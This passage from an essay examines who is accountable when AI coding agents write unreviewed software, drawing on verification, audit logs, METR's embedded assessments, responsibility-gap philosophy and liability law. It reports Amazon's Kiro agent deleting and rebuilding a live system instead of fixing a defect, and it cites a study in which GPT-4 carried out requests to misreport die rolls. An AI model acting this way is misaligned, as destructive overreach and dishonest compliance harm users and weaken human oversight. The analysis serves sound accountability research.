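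A company that lets an agent write the program, the specification and the proof therefore learns little from the checker's approval. If a person who knows the business has read the specification, and someone has compared the model with the real system, the company knows before release that certain harms will not happen. This restores the second condition of accountability for those harms. A rule against merging unproved changes would also give the company some control. The proof is less help in explaining an accident. Investigators can rule out the causes that the proof excludes, but they won't learn from it why the shop retries after ten seconds. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different things.

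### Asking an AI system to explain the code

An engineer who has never read the payment code can give it to an agent, ask how it works, and within a minute or two get an explanation that is often right. The agent will answer repeated questions at any hour, unlike the colleague who wrote the old system and now works elsewhere. If agents can do this for any part of the software, perhaps nobody needs to understand a part until it matters.

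How far the engineer can rely on the answer depends on how well agents understand code, which is hard to separate from how well they edit it. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) tried to separate the two in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*. They generated 6,840 programming tasks from scratch, gradually making them larger, and gave them to eight language models without tools and to six agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They then added a harder task that mainly tested understanding.

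| What the agent had to do | Largest size | How agents did as the task grew |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a change through functions that call one another | 200 functions | Mostly near-perfect |
| Find the functions to change among irrelevant ones | 200 irrelevant functions | Mostly near-perfect |
| Work out which branch of the code would run | 200 steps | Mostly near-perfect |
| Follow extra instructions while editing | 200 instructions | Worse at 200, except for Opus |
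| Separate the shared logic of two programs from their differences | 200 lines each | Accuracy fell |

The models without tools got worse on all of the first four tasks, but the agents usually did not, because they searched the code with a command or wrote a small script to do the work. For example, an agent can find every use of a payment ID by searching for it.

A search helps much less with the last task. Balepur and colleagues took two programs that did the same calculations except on a few lines, and disguised the similarity by renaming variables, reordering lines, splitting one line into several, and writing 3a as a + a + a. The agent had to move everything equivalent into a shared part and leave only the real differences behind. Accuracy fell as the programs grew and as the number of differences rose from one to three to five.

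The agents preserved the programs' behaviour in more than 90% of cases. Most failures came from leaving too much code in the separate parts because the agents had not found the lines that differed. Accuracy improved most when the researchers stopped renaming the variables, so the agents may have relied heavily on names. On a separate set of real bug-fixing tasks, the number of times an agent read or analysed code predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines it edited, but both correlations were weak (−0.20 and −0.16).

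These programs were artificial, the companies have since released stronger models, and the experiment tested edits rather than explanations to people. Still, the weakness it found would matter for the double charge. Suppose the code keeps the payment's ID in a variable called "original_id", but another function overwrites it with a new ID before the retry. An agent that relies on the name will tell the engineer that each retry reuses the original ID. That explanation is clear but wrong, and an engineer who doesn't know the code has no particular reason to doubt it.

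She can check the agent's explanation by asking for a prediction. If the retry reuses the ID, a simulated bank that takes the money and loses the reply should receive the same ID twice. The test takes minutes, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounded. An engineer who gets several predictions right herself, including some about changes she hasn't made yet, has begun to understand the code. The agent has then worked as a tutor, and the company again has a person who understands the system.

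Other questions have no such test. The directors want to know why the shop released code with this fault, and an agent that reads the code months later can only guess at what the first agent and the reviewer were thinking. An explanation on demand also doesn't help with faults that nobody asks about. On the Saturday of the double charges everyone knows what to ask, but by then thousands of customers have paid twice. So if a person tests the answers, the method can restore the third condition, that someone can explain. It restores the second only if somebody asks the right question before the release.

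### Records of how agents made the change

An investigator needs a record made at the time to find out what the first agent did. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a standard record. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software. They have not reported the system in operation.

Each session with an agent would produce a timestamped log of the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, every tool it used and what the tool returned. When the developer commits the code, or saves it as a numbered version, the system would create a statement linking that version to every session that affected it. The statement would list the models, tools and guidelines, the task, the start and end times, and a named owner, whom Kainan and Hershman call the accountable user. It would also include a digest of each log, a short fingerprint that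 changes if anyone alters a single character. The system would then sign the statement. Before a release, an automatic gate could refuse any version whose statement is missing or does not match the logs.

With these records, together with the test results and the approvals on the pull request, the shop could reconstruct much of the story:

| Question after the double charges | Where to look | What stays open |
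|---|---|---|
| What did the developer ask for? | The prompt | Whether she thought about repeated charges |
| Did the agent consider the payment's ID? | Its written reasoning and the files it opened | Whether that reasoning reflects what actually led to its choice |
| Could the tests have caught the fault? | The tests and the simulated bank's replies | Which other faults nobody tested for |
| Who let the change through? | The named approval | Whether that person read or understood it |

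Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the bank's documentation, read that a retry should reuse the ID, and then created a new one. The shop would look for a fault in the agent. If the documentation had nothing about IDs, the shop should improve the documentation, and the shop's other code probably has the same fault. The code is identical in both cases, so the shop needs the log to tell them apart.

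Kainan and Hershman note that a signature shows who produced a statement and that nobody has edited it since. It does not show that the statement is true or complete, and it cannot prevent someone from deleting the whole record. Their format requires an owner but makes the list of human reviewers optional. A company could therefore have a valid, signed record that gives somebody's email address as the owner, even though no person reviewed the change.

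*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares what the providers of four current coding agents demand of users in their terms with what the products do and record. It draws on 121 documents about GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and covers nine points in the work, from assigning a task to releasing the result. The terms often make users responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show whether a user had done so. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change.

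Cursor is the clearest case. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but it also offers a product that evaluates changes against criteria the user set earlier and records the result as an approval. That approval looks the same whether a person or Cursor's classifier made the judgement. Ordinary contract law may well leave the duty with the user either way, as Farrag and Saber accept, but an investigator could not tell from the approval whether anyone had carried it out. GitHub's rule is stricter. Its Copilot agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, so a person has to, but again nothing shows how carefully that person reviewed it.

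The study covers what companies publish, not what their customers do, and searches for missing statements can easily go wrong. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that the documentation lacked something, and other people who reread the pages refuted five. A careful firm may also keep better records of its own. It could ask each approver to write down one thing they checked, such as "I simulated a lost reply and the bank charged the customer once." A colleague can repeat that check, and an approver who checked nothing would have to lie rather than just click a button.

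Good records do much to meet the third condition and help with the fourth, because they let the company find the person or supplier who ought to answer. They can inform someone before the harm only if a person or a gate uses them before the release. They also cannot make up for a nominal owner's lack of time to understand the change.

### Inspectors inside the company

An outside inspector can ask questions that employees have not thought of or would rather not ask. The most developed arrangements of this kind are at AI companies, and they cover the risks of the companies' models and research more than individual pieces of code.

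METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has quickly gained much better access to Anthropic. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026), relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR could also test the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it.

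METR was already carrying out a second assessment inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions.

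According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and tell readers which findings depended on that evidence. This is better than letting the company edit the text, because readers at least know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

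OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model about to go on sale.

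### Whether outsiders could correct Anthropic's account

METR's inspectors saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so their work is a rare test of what inspectors can achieve. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic also credited Claude in the report with a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software.

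The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate for that figure, but it gives readers little idea of how close to two it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

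The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

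METR's estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of a standard capability index gives 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while the same calculation with models from every developer gives 1.4. These figures also measure something slightly different from the August claim, because they include progress unrelated to AI assistance. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR therefore showed that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than the private evidence, but not that its "not yet" was false.

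METR (2026) had already objected in May that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample and questions were too weak. Outsiders can evidently criticise a company that gives them access without losing that access.

Readers outside Anthropic, however, cannot repeat the analysis because they cannot see most of the key evidence. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is better because METR does not profit when Anthropic looks safe, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access and much of the data. After an earlier review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing for information, and Boeing did not tell it about the more powerful version of MCAS.

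An inspector also needs people who can answer questions, and METR's interviews were useful because the employees could. If none of the shop's engineers has read the retry code, an inspector who asks them how it works will end up testing the code, reading the logs and asking an agent, just as the engineers would. An experienced inspector might still ask what happens when the bank's reply goes missing, and the shop would then learn about the fault in time to fix it.

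In Bovens's terms, METR is part of a forum. It can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, which strengthens Anthropic's duty to explain and can give the company's leaders knowledge they lacked. It cannot stop a release or impose a penalty, and the worst it can do on its own is damage Anthropic's reputation.

### The auditors in the White House accord

The US government has now asked for outside auditors as well. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them and to form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to *What's In A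 Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

On this timetable, a company can choose its auditor a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Companies will also hire their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work a reason to be lenient, much as Boeing's authorised representatives had. Good standards could reduce this problem by guaranteeing access to internal records and protecting auditors from dismissal over an unwelcome finding. They would also need to require auditors to report serious faults to someone outside the company, a duty Boeing's representatives did not clearly have.

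## Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible

An auditor with complete records may still find nobody who deserves blame. In the double-charge case, the auditor might find that the developer and the reviewer both took reasonable care, and that neither could have known about the bank's missing replies. The agent wrote the faulty code, but blaming an agent achieves nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates such responsibility gaps or only makes an old problem more visible.

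### Matthias's argument

The term comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary objects. If someone lights a candle in the usual way and burns down the house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual works as a transfer of control, because it tells users what a machine will do and lets them decide how to use it. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The argument runs as follows:

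1. We can fairly blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. Such machines will sometimes make mistakes, because they learn by trial and error.
4. People will keep using them, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.
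5. Some harms will therefore occur for which we cannot fairly blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias accepts that we could blame the manufacturer for hiding the risk from buyers, but not for the wait itself.

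The argument applies less well to coding agents than to the lifts. Nobody can predict exactly what an agent will write, but an engineer can read and test its code in a pull request before it reaches customers. Matthias thinks we can rightly hold programmers responsible for ordinary code because people can inspect and correct it. With AI-written code, the responsibility gap arises only if nobody inspects and corrects it.

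Matthias would reply that human supervision is sometimes "either in principle or for economic reasons impossible". His example is a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. By contrast, an online shop that employs engineers but saves money by not having them read code has made a choice, and the directors can ask whoever made it to defend it.

### The problem of many hands

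Blame was hard to assign long before machines could learn. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among government officials, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and killed several of them. Faulty software was only one cause, and many people had contributed to the others. Nissenbaum also complained that people accepted bugs as inevitable and used computers as scapegoats.

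The problem of many hands differs from Matthias's gap in what the people involved collectively knew. Suppose one engineer at the shop knew that the bank sometimes loses replies, another knew that each retry got a new ID, and a tester knew that the simulated bank always replied. Together they knew enough to prevent the double charge, and might have done so in a ten-minute meeting. Now suppose instead the agent had written thousands of retries correctly, its reviewers had caught every planted fault of this kind, and nobody had any sign that this retry was different. Combining everyone's knowledge would not have prevented the double charge.

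Many hands is probably the more common problem in software companies. It is also easier to reduce, because a company can keep better records and assign someone to bring scattered knowledge together.

### Whether machines create a special gap

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher summarises the argument of Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

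In the second half of this argument, Tigard concedes most of Matthias's position, since Matthias also thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone in such cases. They disagree about whether anything is missing when no one can fairly be blamed. A customer who went overdrawn because of the double charge will probably feel that something is missing.

Tigard makes a better point when he says that human adults also "fail to provide adequate reasons for their decisions", and we demand answers from them anyway (quoted in Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025, *Mele's Digital Zygote*). Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant agree in *Find the Gap* that people often lack full knowledge and control, and that we would hardly ever hold anyone responsible if this were always an excuse. They justify blame partly on the grounds that it helps people become more responsible. Blaming a developer for a careless merge may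 lead her to ask about lost replies next time, but it teaches her much less if she could not have done anything differently.

Søgaard and Stamatiou reach Tigard's conclusion by a different argument. Training a neural network starts from random numbers and uses random batches of data, so it can produce any of a vast number of results. They conclude that developers cannot tell which of the network's outputs were foreseeable, and so seem to be responsible either for all of them or for none. But Søgaard and Stamatiou think the same is true of human actions, so machines create no new gap in responsibility.

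This sets the standard of foresight too high. Suppose a manager knows that 2% of an agent's payment changes are faulty, and the shop merges 500 of them a year. She should expect about ten faulty changes and can foresee that she needs a way to catch them, even if she cannot say which ones they will be. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a particular lift will work properly, but people can know that they should take precautions without such a guarantee.

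### Answering for the decision to delegate

A manager who can foresee the need for precautions can be held responsible for whether she took them. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues on similar grounds that responsibility gaps do not exist, because either no one is to blame for a harm or the blame falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the main question is whether the machine's risk was morally acceptable. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) describes a stricter view, held by Nagenborg and colleagues, that engineers are professionally responsible for the machines they build even when they cannot control them.

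Two managers show how far this reply goes. The first wants agents to write and review the shop's payment code. Before allowing it, she has engineers plant 300 faults, including several that appear only when the bank's response is lost, and the AI reviewer finds them all. This justifies 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 100 such faults. She also releases each change to a few customers first. Months later, an undocumented quirk in the bank's systems causes double charges that she could not have predicted from these checks. She still owes the directors an explanation, and the shop still has to put things right, but she does not deserve blame. She knew some risk remained, and she can say why she thought it acceptable.

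The second manager buys the same tools, sees that all the tests pass and never asks what they cover. If she had asked whether they cover a missing reply from the bank, she would have learned that the simulated bank always replies. She did not know about the fault, but she had the time and authority to find out, so her ignorance is a poor excuse.

Suppose the undocumented quirk had hit the second manager's shop instead. She would have been just as careless, but careful tests would have missed the fault too. The directors could fairly criticise how she runs her department, but not blame her for these charges. Blaming people for careless delegation therefore closes the responsibility gap only for harms that reasonable checks would have prevented.

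The number of harms for which no one can fairly be blamed depends on which checks count as reasonable, and the industry has not settled this for AI-written code. Søgaard and Stamatiou point out that even good standards cannot eliminate harm from complex models. A low standard makes managers look blameless more often without making anyone safer, which is a reason not to let companies set it alone.

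### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the nearest human operator, even though the operator had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

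On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also made the software wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. A few months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

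The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, which her lawyers disputed. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against their complacency. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

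Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea. She had a brake pedal and, if the NTSB was right, needed only to look up, so she had both control and the chance to know. But her job was to watch a machine that usually worked, which people do badly even when they try. Uber relied on her to do it alone after removing a second operator and a second braking system. It was fair to blame her for some of what happened, but much less fair that nobody else faced a criminal penalty.

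Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply the idea to software. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a cost-tracking service but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that Amazon blamed a human for a failure that no human could have prevented.

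Nobody could have interrupted the agent in time, but somebody could have limited its permissions beforehand. If the engineer chose those permissions and knew what the agent could do with them, it is fair to blame the engineer in part. If the engineer just had the permissions the company gives everyone in that job, the fault belongs to whoever designed them. Medsker and Virmani add that Amazon's rule requiring two people's approval had never covered agents, which also points to a decision made by more senior people.

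### When it is fair to make someone the owner

The Claude Code team's rule that whoever merges a change owns it could easily turn developers into crumple zones, who take the blame for failures they had little control over. Many seem willing to accept the responsibility. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) draws on the writings of four early users of coding agents and a later survey of other developers. It reports that agents were doing much more of the work by 2026 than in 2025, but people were still accountable for it.

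Ownership is easiest to defend as a duty to repair. On the Saturday of the double charges, somebody has to turn off the retry, and naming that person in advance saves time whether or not she did anything wrong. A duty to explain is reasonable too if the owner has good records and time to study them. *Owning Decisions* notes that blame also requires control and knowledge.

An owner cannot meet these conditions just by volunteering to be responsible. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. A developer who clicks "merge" can promise to answer questions and put things right, and others can hold her to that, but her promise does not mean she could have seen the fault.

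To have control, the owner needs the authority to refuse a change, ask for a smaller one or delay the release, and she has to be able to use it without damaging her career. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different support. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides because these attracted attention from above. A software company can look for the same problem by counting how often owners rejected an agent's change in the past six months and finding out what happened to those owners afterwards. If nobody rejected one, it is more likely that the owners can't use their authority in practice than that the agent is excellent.

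The owner also needs time to learn what the change does, what the tests covered and what will happen if it is wrong. A developer who merges eight changes in an eight-hour day can spend up to an hour on each. One who merges 60 can spend at most eight minutes on each. If finding the double charge takes an hour, the company cannot fairly blame the second developer for missing it. It could still blame her for merging a payment change that she knew she had not checked, provided she was free to leave it until the next day. If she had to merge it that day, the manager who set the pace should be held responsible for the faults that nobody had time to find.

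The same test helps when an agent merges changes by itself under a standing instruction. An engineer who receives an alert after the merge had no control beforehand, so she may be responsible for fixing a fault but not to blame for it. The person who wrote the instruction decided which changes the agent could merge and which checks they had to pass. That person can fairly be held responsible for letting the agent change payment code at all, though perhaps not for a particular faulty line.

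### Why vague instructions make cheating easier

So far the owner has lacked knowledge because the company gave her too little time. People may also prefer not to know how a machine reaches the goal they set. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents, so lying could gain someone at most 25 cents.

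The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, using one of three ways to instruct it. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

| How people reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported them personally | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
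| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | The set with only true reports | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | The dial set fully to "maximize accuracy" | 12% to 16% |

The paper rounds the last figure to about 15%. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, gives the range of 12% to 16%.

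The dial had seven settings, and only one counted as honest. People choosing at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, so the low figure alone is weak evidence. But the participants did not choose at random, since between a third and a half of the dishonest ones chose the extreme setting, "maximize profit". That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

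Köbis and colleagues explain the results by noting that many people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. A rule such as "if the die shows one, report six" spells out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out which numbers to change, and can believe they never asked for a false report. Yet honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who had to write out the rules, which the researchers had not expected. Having a machine carry out the lie seems to make lying easier even when the instructions are explicit.

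Instructions in ordinary language produced less cheating than the dial. In a later experiment, people wrote instructions for either a human or a language model. The writers classed about 25% of these instructions as requests to cheat, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

When the instructions asked for full cheating, however, human agents complied only 42% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a similar game about taxes, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective remedy. General reminders about honesty worked less well.

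The game's dial resembles many business targets, though a game played for 25 cents cannot show how managers behave. A manager who tells agents to halve the time before each release has not told them to skip the test for lost replies, and may feel innocent if they do. Human engineers might have objected to skipping it, while agents may find the quickest way to meet the target.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. A company could follow this advice by having managers write down which shortcuts an agent must not take to reach a target, such as merging a payment change before testing what happens when a reply is lost. Managers could not then claim that they had never thought of those shortcuts.

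### Accountability sinks

A company can also arrange its work so that nobody has to answer for a decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that separates the people a decision affects from anyone who could change it. In one of his examples, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport killed 440 squirrels in a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions written by people who were not there. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

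Committees, rulebooks and AI reviewers can all become accountability sinks, but in different ways. If a committee approved the payment retry, each member can say that the others agreed. The directors can still question each member separately about what they knew, and the minutes may show who objected. With a rulebook, the directors have nobody to question, because the clerk who applied it had no choice. But anyone can read the rule, see that it doesn't account for lost replies and ask its author to change it. A rulebook can also protect people, because a clerk with no discretion is harder to bribe or bully.

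An AI reviewer has no members who can give evidence about what they were thinking, as a committee does, and no written rule that settles each case. If the directors ask why it approved the retry, it will produce a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the real cause. Engineers can rerun its decision to find out what influenced it, which they can't do with a committee, but this helps only if somebody does it and has the authority to act on the result.

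Whether the shop's AI reviewer becomes an accountability sink therefore depends largely on where complaints go. If they stop with a support worker who can only tell customers that the system verified the payment, nobody with the power to change the reviewer will hear about the double charges. If they reach the engineer who writes the reviewer's instructions, she can add a check for lost replies, and the directors can ask her why it was missing.

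## Who pays when unreviewed software causes harm

Improving checks after a failure does not compensate customers for what they have already lost. Courts can order compensation without finding that anyone deserves blame, but how much people recover depends on whom they sue, where they live and what kind of loss they suffered.

Suppose a small Delaware company sells access-control software, which decides who may open which files. As at StrongDM, agents write and test the code and nobody reads it. One customer is a photo-storage service with users in the United States and Germany. In 2027 an agent changes the login code to make it faster, but the change also leaves the accounts of dismissed employees working. An intruder buys a former employee's password, copies thousands of private albums, deletes others and takes the service offline for four days. The service loses $3 million. Some users lose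 the only copies of their family photographs, and the intruder blackmails others.

The intruder owes them all compensation but has vanished. That leaves the seller, the AI provider whose agent wrote the code, and the seller's directors.

### Negligence when nobody reads code any more

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. If an intruder exploits a fault in security software, the intruder's crime probably doesn't excuse the seller, because a break-in is the most foreseeable result of such a fault. Claimants don't need to know at the start who made the mistake. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they can sue several companies and use the exchange of evidence to find out who controlled the risk.

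Reasonable care is harder to establish. Courts often start with what other firms in the trade do. As long as most makers of security software have an engineer read every change to the login code, a seller that doesn't will struggle to justify itself, but once most of them have stopped, the seller can say it followed common practice.

American courts do not treat custom as decisive, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm after their crews missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court held the owners responsible, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. The same reasoning should apply to software companies, even though they are giving up an old precaution rather than being slow to adopt a new one. A dangerous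 omission doesn't become reasonable because a whole industry agrees on it, though an industry need not keep a precaution just because it was once customary.

Hand later proposed a formula for deciding which precautions a careful person takes. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For human review, this becomes

cost of the review < (chance of harm without it − chance of harm with it) × size of the harm

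Suppose an hour of a security engineer's time costs $200 and a break-in would cost the people affected a total of $20 million. If no other reviewer has checked the change, an hour of her review might reduce the chance of a break-in from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. That reduction is worth $600, so skipping the review is negligent. If AI reviewers have already found most of what she would find, her review might only reduce the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 0.5 in 100,000. That reduction is worth $100, so skipping the review is reasonable.

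Courts rarely have such numbers, but under the formula, the two sides would argue about how many faults a person would catch after the AI reviewers had finished. A seller can offer evidence on this if it plants faults and has engineers read a sample of its code. If it has never measured this, it can only cite what its competitors do.

In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) makes the seller's best argument. People who read code have always missed some defects, so a process run entirely by agents only has to be better than the human one. He doesn't claim that agents have reached that point. He also expects judges to hold whoever signed off on the release responsible. In a claim for damages, the judge would more often hold the seller responsible, because employers generally pay for their employees' negligence.

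AI providers might face a stricter test. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* suggests that courts may eventually ask whether providers used a professional level of care in designing and maintaining their services. A court would then compare the provider with competent specialists, but the specialists would first have to agree on what competence requires.

The photo service may recover nothing by suing for negligence. Its $3 million loss is purely financial, and in many American states a business with such a loss has to rely on its contract, where it could have bargained over the risk. The service's American users have no contract with the seller, but they face similar limits on recovering financial losses, and courts disagree about when a leak of private data is enough of an injury to sue over.

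### What the contracts leave

Suppose the seller's contract promises that the software will work substantially as described, disclaims every other promise and caps the seller's liability at a year's fees, or $60,000. If the photo service proves a breach, it recovers at most 2% of its loss. It may recover even less, because most technology contracts exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, according to an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance cited in *Agent Liability and Insurance* (2026).

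Courts usually enforce these clauses between businesses, though rarely to protect a seller that lied. If the seller had falsely assured the photo service that experienced engineers check every change, a court might not enforce the cap. So a company that has stopped reading its code should be careful what its sales staff tell customers about review.

Stanford Law School complains that this wording has barely changed since engineers wrote and reviewed every line. Its commentary suggests that a confident seller could offer a new kind of warranty, based on its satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios it tests or the accuracy of its replicas, but says nobody has done so. Investors would see it as volunteering for liability. A narrower promise, such as "A dismissed employee loses access within one minute, or we pay up to $5 million," would probably serve the photo service better because it is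 easier to understand and check than a satisfaction score.

The seller could try to recover its own losses from the AI provider, but it would face the same kind of clauses. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from the providers of nine AI coding tools, as of February 2026. The providers consistently give users rights in the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms tell users to evaluate the output, "including using human review as appropriate". A seller that forbids human review would have to argue that it was never appropriate for login code.

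The terms differ more in how they handle losses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require their own users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims, so if a customer of the photo service sued one of these providers, the seller might have to pay. OpenAI gives business customers some protection against claims about output, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

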